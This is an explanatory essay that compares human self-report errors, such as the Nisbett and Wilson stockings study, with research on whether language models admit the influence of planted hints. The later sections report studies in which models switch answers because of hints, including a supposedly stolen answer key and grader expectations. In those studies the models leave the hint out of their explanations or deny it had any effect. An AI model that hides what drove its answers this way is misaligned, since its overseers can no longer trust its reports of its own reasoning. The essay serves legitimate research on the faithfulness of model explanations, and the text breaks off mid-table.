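# Human errors in self-report as a standard for judging what language models say about their own focus and reasons

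## What is being compared when people and language models report on themselves?

A *self-report* is what a person or a model says about its own mental or computational process. A shopper gives one when she says she chose the grey wool coat because it looked warm. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, gives one when it answers a question about a rental contract and then says which sentence decided its answer. Psychologists have checked reports like the shopper's against experiments since the 1970s, and AI researchers now run comparable checks on models. The accuracy of people's self-reports can therefore be a starting point for deciding how accurate a model's ought to be.

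Both reports sound reasonable, which settles nothing. The shopper may have taken the grey coat because it hung at the end of the rack, without noticing that its position mattered. The contract sentence may be the one a lawyer would point to, while the model would have given the same answer without it. To find out, a psychologist can rehang the coats in different orders and count which ones people take, and an engineer can delete the sentence and run the model again. The result is the *ground truth*, the independent measurement against which researchers score a self-report. (Ground truth is easier to get for the model. It can meet the same document twice with no memory of the first time. The shopper can't, so experiments on people often have to compare groups.)

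The model's statement about the contract is a *focus report*, a self-report of which parts of the available information the person or model attended to or used. *Information use* is the effect a piece of information has on an answer, measured by changing or removing the information and seeing whether the answer changes. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) gives an example with a school arithmetic problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly answered 623, but when the researchers inserted a short misleading statement, it answered 622 in nine out of ten trials. In a separate query, they asked the model whether the insertion would change its answer, and it output "No", which was wrong when judged against the trials as ground truth.

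### Being right and having access

*Confabulation* is a sincere explanation that is not based on the process it claims to describe. When applied to models, the word does not imply sincerity. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and explain how it had written it. The explanation listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do. Comșa and Shanahan think the model was most likely mimicking the human self-reports in its training text. People may do something similar. According to Von Eckhardt's (2017) summary in *Introspection, psychology of*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their responses using an implicit common-sense theory instead of introspection.

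A confabulated report can be correct. Most people who buy winter coats care about warmth, so a shopper who says she bought hers for warmth will usually be right, even if she is relying only on a general idea of why people buy coats. Checking whether her answer is correct therefore isn't enough to distinguish her from someone who knows her own reasons.

An *outside observer* is a person or model that guesses another's process from public evidence alone. Comparing self-reports with an outside observer's guesses can help test for *privileged access*, which is information about one's own process that an equally informed observer lacks. If a stranger sees the same coats and the same purchase, and names the shopper's reason correctly as often as the shopper does, the shopper's accuracy is not evidence of privileged access.

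Results are mixed on whether language models can predict their own behaviour better than other models can. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how a hint in a multiple-choice question would affect Qwen3-8B's answers. Qwen3-8B got 83.4% of the predictions exactly right, and Llama-3.1-8B got 58.1%. The gap suggests privileged access, although a generally stronger model may predict better without it. Zeng and colleagues found cases where a Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model did, and saw no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) also provides evidence against such an advantage, since rewording the questions so that they no longer concerned the model itself made no difference to the results.

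### Four things a report can be about

"Why that coat?" can mean several things, and each needs its own check.

| What the report is about | What the shopper might say | Ground truth | Comparable question for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cause of a judgment | "The music in the shop had nothing to do with it." | Judgments with and without the suspected cause | Did the hint in the prompt change your answer? |
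| The choice made | "Yes, this is the coat I picked." | A record of the choice | Is this the answer you gave? |
| The weight given to each factor | "Warmth counted twice as much as price." | Weights fitted to many choices | How much did each feature count? |
| The place attended to | "I hardly looked at the price tags." | An eye-tracking record | Which part of the document did you attend to? |

The weights need the most explanation because nobody can observe them in a single purchase. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose between options that, like rental homes, varied on several attributes, and then report how they believed they had chosen. The researchers used computational modelling to infer the process from the choices and compared it with the reports.

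A human score on one row of the table can't stand in for a score on another. The shopper may know from comparing dozens of coats over the years that warmth matters more to her than price, yet have no idea that the rack position influenced her choice today. The scores are also in different units. An experiment on swapped choices yields the share of people who notice the swap, while an experiment on weights may yield a correlation between reported and fitted weights, so 70 percent on the first can't be compared with 0.7 on the second. A model that matches people at reporting weights has therefore not shown that it would match them at reporting causes.

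The shopper can also look at a price tag without using it to make her choice. Velichkovsky, Mukhin and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, warn that gaze results from several interacting processes, including the visual salience of objects, the distance between them and the demands of the task. An eye tracker therefore gives good evidence of where someone looked, but much weaker evidence of how she used what she saw. A focus report can be about either, so a researcher has to decide which one to score.

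### How a transformer uses its input

A text-only language model has no eyes to track. It does have a component called attention, and the name invites confusion.

The transformer is the standard design behind the GPT, Gemini and Claude models. It cuts a text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention step that lets every token gather information from other tokens and a second step that processes each token on its own. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, gives the example of the word "bank", where a nearby "river" helps to show that it means a riverside and not a business that handles payments.

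Suppose the model is updating its numbers for "bank" in the phrase "the river bank". It computes a relevance score for each token so far (models of this type can draw only on the current token and earlier ones). Let the scores be 0 for "the", 2 for "river" and 0 for "bank" itself. The model converts them into *attention weights* that add up to one:

weight of a token = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens so far

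"River" gets a weight of about 0.79 and the other two get about 0.11 each. The model multiplies the information from each token by its weight, sums the results, and adds the sum to what it already had for "bank". Each *attention head* does this with its own set of scores, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of heads, according to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025). The paper also notes that attention is the only mechanism that mixes information between tokens, so a contract sentence can affect the answer only through attention. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers for the final token into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it and repeats the procedure.

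A large attention weight doesn't necessarily mean that the model was concentrating on that token in the way the shopper might concentrate on a collar. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) describes human attention as the flexible control of limited resources, and adds that its relationship to the machine-learning tool is not always clear. Barbero and colleagues found that in a typical prompt to Llama 405B, a large model from Meta, almost 80% of the attention fell on the marker that opens the text, a token with no meaningful content. Since the weights must add up to one, an attention head can't give zero to everything. In a head that the researchers examined in another model, the opening marker carried the least information to pass on, so a large weight there had almost no effect on the head's output.

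The two kinds of attention sometimes pick out the same words. In *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization*, people read a passage to answer a question about it. The attention weights of transformers trained on the same task, without eye-tracking data, could explain how the readers distributed their attention. This correspondence in what gets selected doesn't show a shared mechanism, a caution that Velichkovsky and colleagues apply to all such comparisons.

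### Measuring influence by removal

A more direct way to measure what a model used is to remove some text and see how the output changes. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines text as influencing a model if removing it would substantially affect what the model generates.

The simplest procedure is *leave-one-out*. A researcher runs the model on the whole contract and records the probability of its answer, say 0.90, then deletes one sentence and measures the probability of the same answer again. If it drops to 0.35, the sentence's influence is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. If it drops to 0.89, the influence is 0.01 and the sentence hardly mattered. The researcher then restores the sentence and repeats the test for each of the others.

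Attention weights and removal can identify different tokens as important. When the small model Phi-3.5-mini listed the distances of three field goals described in a football report, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the token with the highest average attention weight seemed arbitrary, while removal identified tokens related to the statement.

For a report about what the model *used*, the better ground truth comes from removing one passage at a time (leave-one-out), because this tests whether each passage affected the answer. But removal can miss duplicated evidence. If the contract states the notice period twice, deleting either sentence leaves the answer unchanged, so both score near zero even though the model needed one of them. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) lists duplicated evidence among the cases where leave-one-out is worse than the paper's own method at finding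 the passages that human annotators had marked.

Cheng and colleagues also separate information that influences a model from information that is relevant to the question. Human annotators mark the relevant sentences, and a model can name one using common sense about contracts, without any information about what influenced its own answer. A test that scores focus reports against the annotators' marks would count this as accurate self-report.

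*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the reverse case, in which a word influences a model without seeming relevant. The researchers removed single words from the text a model was continuing. With an "and" in place, the most likely next word was "complete", at 14.4%, ahead of "significant" at 12.1%. Without the "and", "complete" fell to 8.5% and "significant" became the most likely. When the researchers asked the same model, it predicted no change. The report was wrong by this measure, but the two words were nearly tied to begin with, so a small influence was enough to reverse their order, and a different next word need not lead to a different final answer. Whether "and" counts as information the model used depends on which outcome the researcher measures.

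### Why some error is to be expected

If attention schema theory is right, even a system equipped to track its own attention would make mistakes about it. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, treat attention as a competition between signals in the brain, and propose that the brain controls this competition better by using a simplified model of it. The model, which they compare to a cartoon sketch, leaves out the mechanisms of attention and sometimes misrepresents what attention is doing. On this theory, people draw on the model when they say what they are aware of, so a rule that failed a language model for any error would fail people too. The theory does not predict how large the errors should be. Only measured human error rates can show that, which is why they matter in choosing a criterion.

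### How to read the scores

Suppose removal shows that four sentences of the contract affected the answer, and the model names five sentences, three of them correctly.

- *Precision* is the share of named items that are right: 3 out of 5, or 0.60.
- *Recall* is the share of the true items that the report names: 3 out of 4, or 0.75. (A model that named every sentence in the contract would have perfect recall and terrible precision.)
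- *Correlation* measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 to 1. If the shopper reports weights of 1, 2 and 3 for price, colour and warmth, and her choices imply 1, 3 and 2, the correlation is 0.5.
- The *baseline* is the score expected without self-knowledge. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, edits to the prompt change a model's answer only 5% of the time, so a model that always predicts "no change" scores 0.95.
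- The *ceiling* is the highest score the measurements allow. If an eye tracker assigns 10 looks in every 100 to the wrong coat, a shopper who reports every look correctly still scores only 0.90.

A raw score is hard to interpret without its baseline and ceiling. An accuracy of 0.85 is poor if the baseline is 0.95, but nearly as good as possible if the baseline is 0.50 and the ceiling is 0.90. This is one reason Zeng and colleagues also report how much each model improves on a dummy predictor.

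## Do people know what caused their judgments?

Much of the case against people's explanations of themselves goes back to one review article, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Nisbett and Wilson gathered experiments in which something had measurably changed what people did, and compared it with the causes people gave. They concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices, and rely on common-sense theories to explain them, though this may feel exactly like looking inward. Such an explanation will be right if the real cause was easy to notice and seems plausible, and otherwise it will probably be wrong.

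Most of the experiments use a *planted cue*, something the experimenter adds or varies because it tends to shift people's answers. The experimenter can measure the cue's effect on their answers and then ask them whether it affected them.

### Stockings, cords, shocks and word pairs

In the most famous study, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row, under the guise of a consumer survey, and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewer asked outright whether position might have had an effect, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misheard or the interviewer were mad. Another 378 people judged four different nightgowns, and they too chose the right-most one far more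 often than its share. (Nobody had planned this. The researchers had been trying to influence people through the smell of the garments, and that didn't work.)

In a 1931 experiment, Norman Maier asked people to tie together the ends of two cords that hung from the ceiling of a room full of poles, pliers and extension cords. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People soon found several solutions, and each time Maier told them to find a different one. Once they had been stuck for some minutes, he casually set one of the cords swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, the person tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other one. When Maier asked how the idea had come to them, one person said, "It just dawned on me," and a psychology professor described an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Even under persistent questioning,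 slightly less than a third mentioned Maier's hint.

Even that third may not have known what helped them. Maier also tried twirling a weight on a cord as a hint, which did not help people solve the problem. Everyone who saw this useless hint before the real one said that the useless hint had helped and denied that the real one had. A twirling weight seems a more plausible reason for thinking of a weight on a cord than a cord that happens to move.

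Nisbett and Stanley Schachter (1966) gave people electric shocks of steadily increasing strength. Some of them first took a placebo pill and heard that it would cause palpitations, irregular breathing, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, which are symptoms people usually report from the shocks themselves. Nisbett and Schachter expected these people to blame the pill for how they felt and so tolerate stronger shocks. They took four times as much current as people who had only the shocks to blame. An interviewer then asked them why they had taken more than average. A typical answer was that the person had built radios as a teenager and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only 3 of 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. When the interviewer explained the hypothesis, people typically found it interesting and thought it probably held for many others, but not for them.

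These interviews are weaker evidence than the stockings study. They were still unpublished when Nisbett and Wilson described them, they cover only 12 people, and the interviewer asked about a specific train of thought (roughly, "my heart is pounding because of the pill"). The experiment measured the effect of the pill and its description, not whether people had that train of thought, so some of the nine who denied having it may have been right.

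The word-pair study came closer to comparing people's reports with an estimate of how many of them the cue had affected. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 male psychology students memorise a list of word pairs and then do a word-association task. One pair was "ocean-moon", which was meant to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs raised the average share of students giving the expected word from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. About a third said the pairs had probably had an effect, but only when the researchers asked specifically about them.

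The figure of a third should be compared with something below 100%, because some students would have given the same answers without the word pairs. If 10% of students say "Tide" without the cue and 20% say it with the cue, the cue caused about half of the "Tide" answers in the cued group, and students with perfect self-knowledge would credit it with about half. The researchers allowed for this by dividing the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the cue had influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244% across the eight words. For some words nobody credited a cue that had worked, and for others far more students credited the cue than it had probably affected.

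That looks a lot like guessing, although the estimates are imprecise. If 40 students saw a given pair, a rise of 10 percentage points is four people, and if chance variation reduced that to two, the ratio would double.

### Causes that people report but that had no effect

People also say they were influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that students reported (less than 0.10 on a seven-point scale). Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

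In another study, 90 students watched a documentary, some with a power saw running in the hall outside and others with the projector out of focus. Neither disturbance detectably affected their ratings of the film. Of the students who heard the saw, 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. Of those who saw the film out of focus, 27% said the same about the focus, a result the researchers called their only demonstration of reasonably good accuracy.

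A test of self-report needs both cues that affect people's judgments and cues that don't. Someone who denied every suggested influence would be wrong about the stockings and right about the film, and someone who agreed with every suggestion would get the reverse. Neither set of answers would demonstrate self-knowledge.

### Strangers make the same mistakes

People who make errors like these could still be consulting a real but poor memory of what went on in their heads. The argument against this possibility depends on outside observers, who have no such memory. If the observers name the same wrong causes, the subjects' reports can be explained without assuming that the subjects remembered anything.

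Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the main test, which Nisbett and Wilson report in detail. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file said that she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader then judged how much she liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed. She also said how these factors had influenced each judgment.

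The researchers established the ground truth by comparing groups. To find the effect of the spilled coffee on liking, for example, they took the average rating from readers whose file included the spill and subtracted the average from readers whose file did not. Observers, who never saw a file, answered questions such as how knowing that someone was physically attractive would influence how much they would like her.

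| Judgment | Correlation of readers' reports with measured effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Observers were about as accurate as readers on every judgment, and reached 0.98 on intelligence.

Both groups did badly on liking, sympathy and flexibility. That isn't very informative by itself, since they could have been wrong for different reasons. But the readers' reports about liking were wrong in nearly the same way as the guesses of people who had never seen the file. A shared idea of what makes people likeable would produce that match, but a vague memory of one's own thinking wouldn't.

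Both groups did very well on intelligence, so the readers' 0.94 is not evidence of privileged access, though it doesn't rule it out. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter criterion, under which a report counts as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, object that similarity between subjects and observers is a confounded test, because more than one explanation could account for it. This seems right for judgments of intelligence, where real access and a shared theory both predict agreement. The objection is much weaker for judgments of liking, because the strangers were wrong about those, so readers with access to their own reasons should have disagreed with them.

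These correlations are uncertain, though, because each compares averages for just five factors. With so few points, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so a figure of 0.14 could reflect no accuracy or a good deal of it. The agreement between readers and observers is more convincing because it was high for all four judgments.

Bibb Latané and John Darley found that a person who overhears what sounds like a seizure in another room is less likely to help when more people overhear it. Their subjects persistently denied that the presence of others had influenced them. People who had only heard the experiments described predicted that the presence of others would not influence them or anyone else.

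### Why the stockings are hard to score

The stockings study doesn't show how many shoppers were wrong about themselves. Nearly all of them denied that position had affected their choice, but the researchers had measured its effect only on the group. Suppose that 20 of the 52 people chose the right-most pair (an invented figure). With four identical pairs and no effect of position, about 13 would have chosen it. Position then accounts for roughly seven extra choices, and the data don't identify who made them. The other 13 people who chose that pair could truthfully say that position had made no difference.

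Position affected a particular shopper's choice if she would have picked a different pair had the pairs been in a different order, and a single choice can't show that. Morris and colleagues' work on attribute weights avoids this problem by collecting many choices from each person. Nisbett and Wilson concede a version of the problem, writing that their cues may often have been necessary for a response but not sufficient, so people may often have been correct that something else mattered more. They also admit that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

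The reasons shoppers gave are a separate problem. The pairs were identical, so a shopper who said that hers had the finer knit was wrong about the stockings, but she may still have been right about why she chose them. Suppose she handled the pairs from left to right and the last one felt best. Its feel then did cause her choice, and its position affected the choice indirectly, by making that pair feel better than the rest. Nisbett and Wilson suggest something similar, that people brought a habit of shopping around and held off on the garments they saw first.

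In a 1978 reply, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued that the original paper defined causality incorrectly, never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and used inappropriate statistical tests in several studies. They reanalysed the data from Nisbett and Bellows and found what they considered clear evidence that subjects did have access to these processes.

Averages can hide accurate individual reports. If the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, and every reader reported this correctly, the average effect and the average reported effect would both be zero. An analysis of averages would not show that every report was right. A design that shows each reader only one version of the file is a poor way to find out whether the real readers were like this.

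Smith and Miller also called the argument unfalsifiable, which is partly right. It says people's reports come from theories and are right or wrong depending on whether the theory is good, so no accuracy score by itself could count against it. But it also predicts that subjects won't do better than observers, which could be refuted. Nisbett and Wilson complicate this test by listing exceptions. A person may know that she has always hated strangers slapping her on the back, what she intended, or what she was attending to, and they would not treat an advantage from any of these as access to the process. These exceptions are so broad that it is hard to say when subjects outperforming observers would count against the argument.

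### Questions that people could have answered

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accept most of the findings but dispute what follows from them. They argue that people can report what they are attending to, or have just attended to, while it is still in short-term memory. If an experimenter asks about something that was never in short-term memory, people have to infer an answer, and they may infer badly.

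Several of the questions in the 1977 review, such as "Why do you suppose you did?", invited a theory. Comparisons between groups are worse, because someone who took the placebo never went through the same shocks without it and so can't remember what difference it made. Similarly, someone asked how a passage missing from her version would have affected her can only predict the effect.

Ericsson and Simon also reexamined Maier's results. People who described the pendulum solution as coming to them in a single step did not recall the hint, but everyone who described more than one step did. Some people may therefore have failed to report the hint because little of a sudden solution stays in attention long enough to be remembered.

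People can be extremely consistent when they report what they already have in mind. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, which Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated the rule they were using on each trial. They failed to put the card where they had said they would on only 11 of 34,408 trials, or about 0.03%. The experiment measured how often people acted on their stated rule, so it leaves open whether something they hadn't noticed led them to adopt that rule.

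The complaint about delay is less persuasive. Ericsson and Simon say that in most of the studies, too much time passed before participants were questioned. But Nisbett and Wilson say that the questions almost always came immediately, often within seconds, and the interviewer in the stockings study asked each shopper for her reasons as soon as she announced her choice.

People can also report their thinking inaccurately when asked about it immediately. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) had 24 students solve four kinds of problem, sometimes while thinking aloud and sometimes in silence with a report straight afterwards. When the students had only their answers in front of them, they forgot a great deal. Their reports on visual pattern puzzles averaged 4.6 statements, compared with 17.7 when they thought aloud. For mental addition, when the students could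 see the original sum again, their reports averaged 13.3 statements, compared with 10.1 when they thought aloud, which suggests that they were filling in steps from their knowledge of how addition works.

Thinking aloud changed the process the students were describing. It lowered their accuracy on the addition problems by 14 percentage points and raised it by 20 points on choices between two gambles. The gambles met the conditions under which Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that thinking aloud won't change the process.

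Peter White tested a related idea, that people report more accurately when they remember the events of the process, and presented the results as a refutation of the 1977 argument. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalyzed White's data and found no evidence for the idea, and a new experiment with 51 undergraduates didn't support it either. These results are only weak evidence that memory never helps, since an experiment with 51 students could easily miss a modest benefit.

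In a 2014 review of supposedly unconscious influences on decisions, Ben Newell and David Shanks set stricter criteria for a test of awareness. It should be reliable, immediate, relevant to the decision, and sensitive enough to detect whatever people do know. The stockings interview was immediate. But its question was not very relevant if shoppers compared the pairs one after another, because it would then have been more useful to ask how they compared them. The interview may not have been very sensitive either, since a shopper who half suspected that position mattered had little encouragement to tell a stranger.

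### Causes and processes

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, raises the more basic objection that critics of introspection have drawn the wrong lesson from the stocking experiment. It argues that they look for knowledge of the psychological causes of a mental process, when the proper target of introspection is the process itself. It also argues that they confuse introspection with reasoning about oneself and with looking back on what one did.

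The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a relatively restrictive account of introspection, on which a person must attend to their ongoing mental states and detect them directly. By that standard, a shopper who answers a question about a choice she has already made isn't introspecting.

This may well be a good defense of introspection, but it doesn't make the shoppers' answers any more accurate. The interviewer asked whether position had affected their choice, virtually all of them said no, and some of them were wrong. If introspection doesn't reveal causes, people who answer questions about causes must be relying on something else, which is more or less what Nisbett and Wilson said. We still have to work out whether to believe such answers, whatever philosophers call the faculty that produces them.

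### How far the findings generalise

In a short essay that reuses the old title, Nisbett (2006), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, calls people "very unreliable informants about why they behaved as they did". The experiments from the 1970s can't support a claim that general. Nisbett and Wilson did not draw a sample from the judgments people ordinarily make. They say openly that they chose their situations in large part because they expected people to be wrong about them. (They add, rather disarmingly, that they were no better at predicting which cues would work than their subjects were at reporting which ones had. Many of the cues they had bet on did nothing.)

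Split-brain patients are the other standard example of people inventing causes. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. In an experiment that Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described in the 1970s, a patient was shown a chicken claw to the left half of his brain, which controlled speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. He then pointed to a chicken with one hand and a shovel with the other. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking half of his brain had never received the snowy scene, so he cannot have been reporting the real reason he chose the shovel, yet his explanation was fluent and apparently sincere. But he lacked that information because of the surgery. In an intact brain the two halves exchange information, and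 the few patients in such experiments also had long histories of epilepsy. The experiments show that a person can invent a cause without noticing, but not how often a shopper does so.

The evidence from ordinary people does support the narrower claim that a cue can shift a group's choices while hardly anyone in the group mentions it, at least when the cue is an odd reason for a choice, such as an item's position on a table. Nisbett and Wilson expected much better reports where an influence is noticeable and plausible, and the judgments of intelligence support this. They also assumed that a person "knows the focus of his attention at any given point in time", so their paper contains no error rate for focus reports.

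Even for reports about causes, the share of people who get it wrong depends on which cue the researcher picks. Virtually everyone wrongly denied that the position of the stockings affected their choice, while only 27% of the students who watched the blurred film wrongly said the blur had lowered their rating. Both figures come from the same paper, and a researcher could get a higher or lower error rate by choosing a different cue.

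## Do language models admit the influence of a planted cue?

An experimenter can plant a cue in a prompt with one line, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". Turpin and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in 2023. They showed that such cues changed language models' answers without appearing in the models' explanations, as *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts.

### The standard test

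Young's version follows a 2025 study by Anthropic and has four steps.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the model's explanation acknowledges the hint.

The acknowledgement rate is the number of kept cases with an acknowledgement, divided by the number of kept cases.

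In a hypothetical test, a researcher asks a model 200 exam questions twice, first plain and then with a professor's opinion added. The model gives the same answer both times on 130 questions, switches to the professor's option on 60, and switches to another option on 10. The researcher counts only the model's explanations for the 60 switches to the professor's option. If 24 of them acknowledge the professor, the acknowledgment rate is 24 ÷ 60, or 40%.

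The ceiling may be slightly below 100%, because models sometimes change their answers for no visible reason. Suppose 3 of the 60 answers would have changed to the same options if the plain question had just been asked again. Then the professor caused only about 57 of the 60 changes, and a model with perfect self-knowledge would score about 95%. This is still better ground truth than the stockings study had, because it links the cue to particular answers.

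The "explanation" is usually the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer, rather than a reply to a question about what influenced it.

### How often models mention the hint

The Anthropic study tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39%.

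Young tested twelve open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with similar hints. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and another model judged that the explanations acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relationship to model size.

How often models acknowledged an influential hint depended almost as much on the kind of hint as on the model. The rate was only 35.5% for a claim that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, and 53.9% for a hint attributed to a professor. It was 69.9% for tags that looked like an answer key, 77.7% for a statement about what the automated grader expected, and 79.4% for an answer supposedly taken from a database without permission.

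DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's version of the test. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the gap.

The models that the public uses for medical advice did worse. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and added a hint stating that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, the models still chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of the wrong-hint cases, and the other two almost never did. The mention rates are lower bounds, because the researchers searched for fixed word patterns and could have missed subtle acknowledgements. They also cover all the wrong-hint cases, including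 those where the model ignored the hint.

Position, the cue in the stockings study, has had little effect in these newer tests. Young's sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, changed only 186 answers in 5,976 attempts, or about 3%, and Young left it out of the comparison of hint types. Afolabi and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option B. The models hardly ever chose B when it was wrong, and none of their explanations mentioned position. Leaving it out wasn't an error, because there was hardly any influence to report.

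### What silence means

An explanation can also mention a hint without giving it as a reason. For the professor hint, Young's judge found acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases, while a second method found it in 97.3%. The second method counted any phrase such as "the professor believes", whereas the judge assessed whether the explanation depended on the hint. So nearly all the explanations mentioned the professor, but only about half presented the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's students remembered the word pairs but said they had named Tide because they liked the box.

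How often models admit the influence of a hint also depends on which text counts as the report. In a rough keyword search, Young found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. But the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a final answer that only names an option would leave out the hint whether or not the model was suppressing it.

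Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that leaves out the hint is often incomplete rather than false. They generated many explanations for each question and checked whether at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 attempts, Google's small Gemma 3 model mentioned the professor hint at least once nearly 90% of the time, while two Llama models stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in tags or formatting, extra attempts barely raised the rate for any of the three models.

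The 90% is less impressive than it sounds. If every explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 independent attempts would include at least one mention about 89% of the time, but someone reading a single explanation would usually not see one. Zaman and Srivastava are right, though, that leaving a hint out of the stated reasoning is a different error from denying an effect when asked about it directly, as the shoppers did.

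Training may also affect what models mention. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that models acknowledged correct hints more than 80% of the time when the hints were written as equations, but often less than 10% of the time when they were given plainly. It suggests that training on human feedback may discourage models from admitting that they relied on leaked information. Young's results don't fully fit this explanation, since models acknowledged the supposedly stolen answers more than any other hint, though that hint also told the model to use the information. If training does have this effect, a model that rarely acknowledges a hint could still represent its influence well but have learned not to write about it.

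In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested eleven models on questions containing hints. The models mentioned the hint unprompted in 20.7% of trials, but when asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes in 99.4%. Mehta concludes that the models omitted the hints deliberately. That doesn't follow, because the original question is still in the conversation when the model answers the second one. The model can find the hint there whether or not it played any part in the first answer.

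Models may also report hints that don't exist. In a separate experiment, Mehta told models to look for hints in questions that had none, and counted them as reporting one in 68.2% of trials. But the count relied on words such as "hint" and "metadata", so a reply saying there were no hints could count as reporting one.

### Naming the cue and denying its effect

The most direct test so far comes from *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models which of two groups to save from death, for example five young people or six old people. The groups had one to ten members and differed in age, gender, wealth, handedness or nationality. Some prompts also included a cue, such as a user's stated preference, a survey result, or the remark that a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant would favor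 one group. Each cue had two versions, one favoring each group.

The cues shifted choices by 15 percentage points on average. Repeating the prompts without a cue shifted them by only 1.1 points, so chance can't explain much of the 15-point shift. On a second set of questions, about age and social class stereotypes, the average shift was 17.7 points.

Some cues backfired, moving the model away from the group the cue favored. With no cue, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 saved the young group in 57% of trials. This rose to 90% when the user expressed a preference for saving the young, but it also rose, to 70%, when the user expressed a preference for saving the old.

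After GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 made their choices, the researchers asked them whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence the decision, what it was, and whether it had affected the choice. The researchers ran both models without extended reasoning and used a third model to sort the replies.

| Model and task | Average choice moved | Trials | Named the cue, said it had an effect | Named the cue, denied any effect |
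|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, saving lives | Against the cue | 2,700 | 16.5% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.2, stereotypes | Against the cue | 2,400 | 24.6% | 75.4% |
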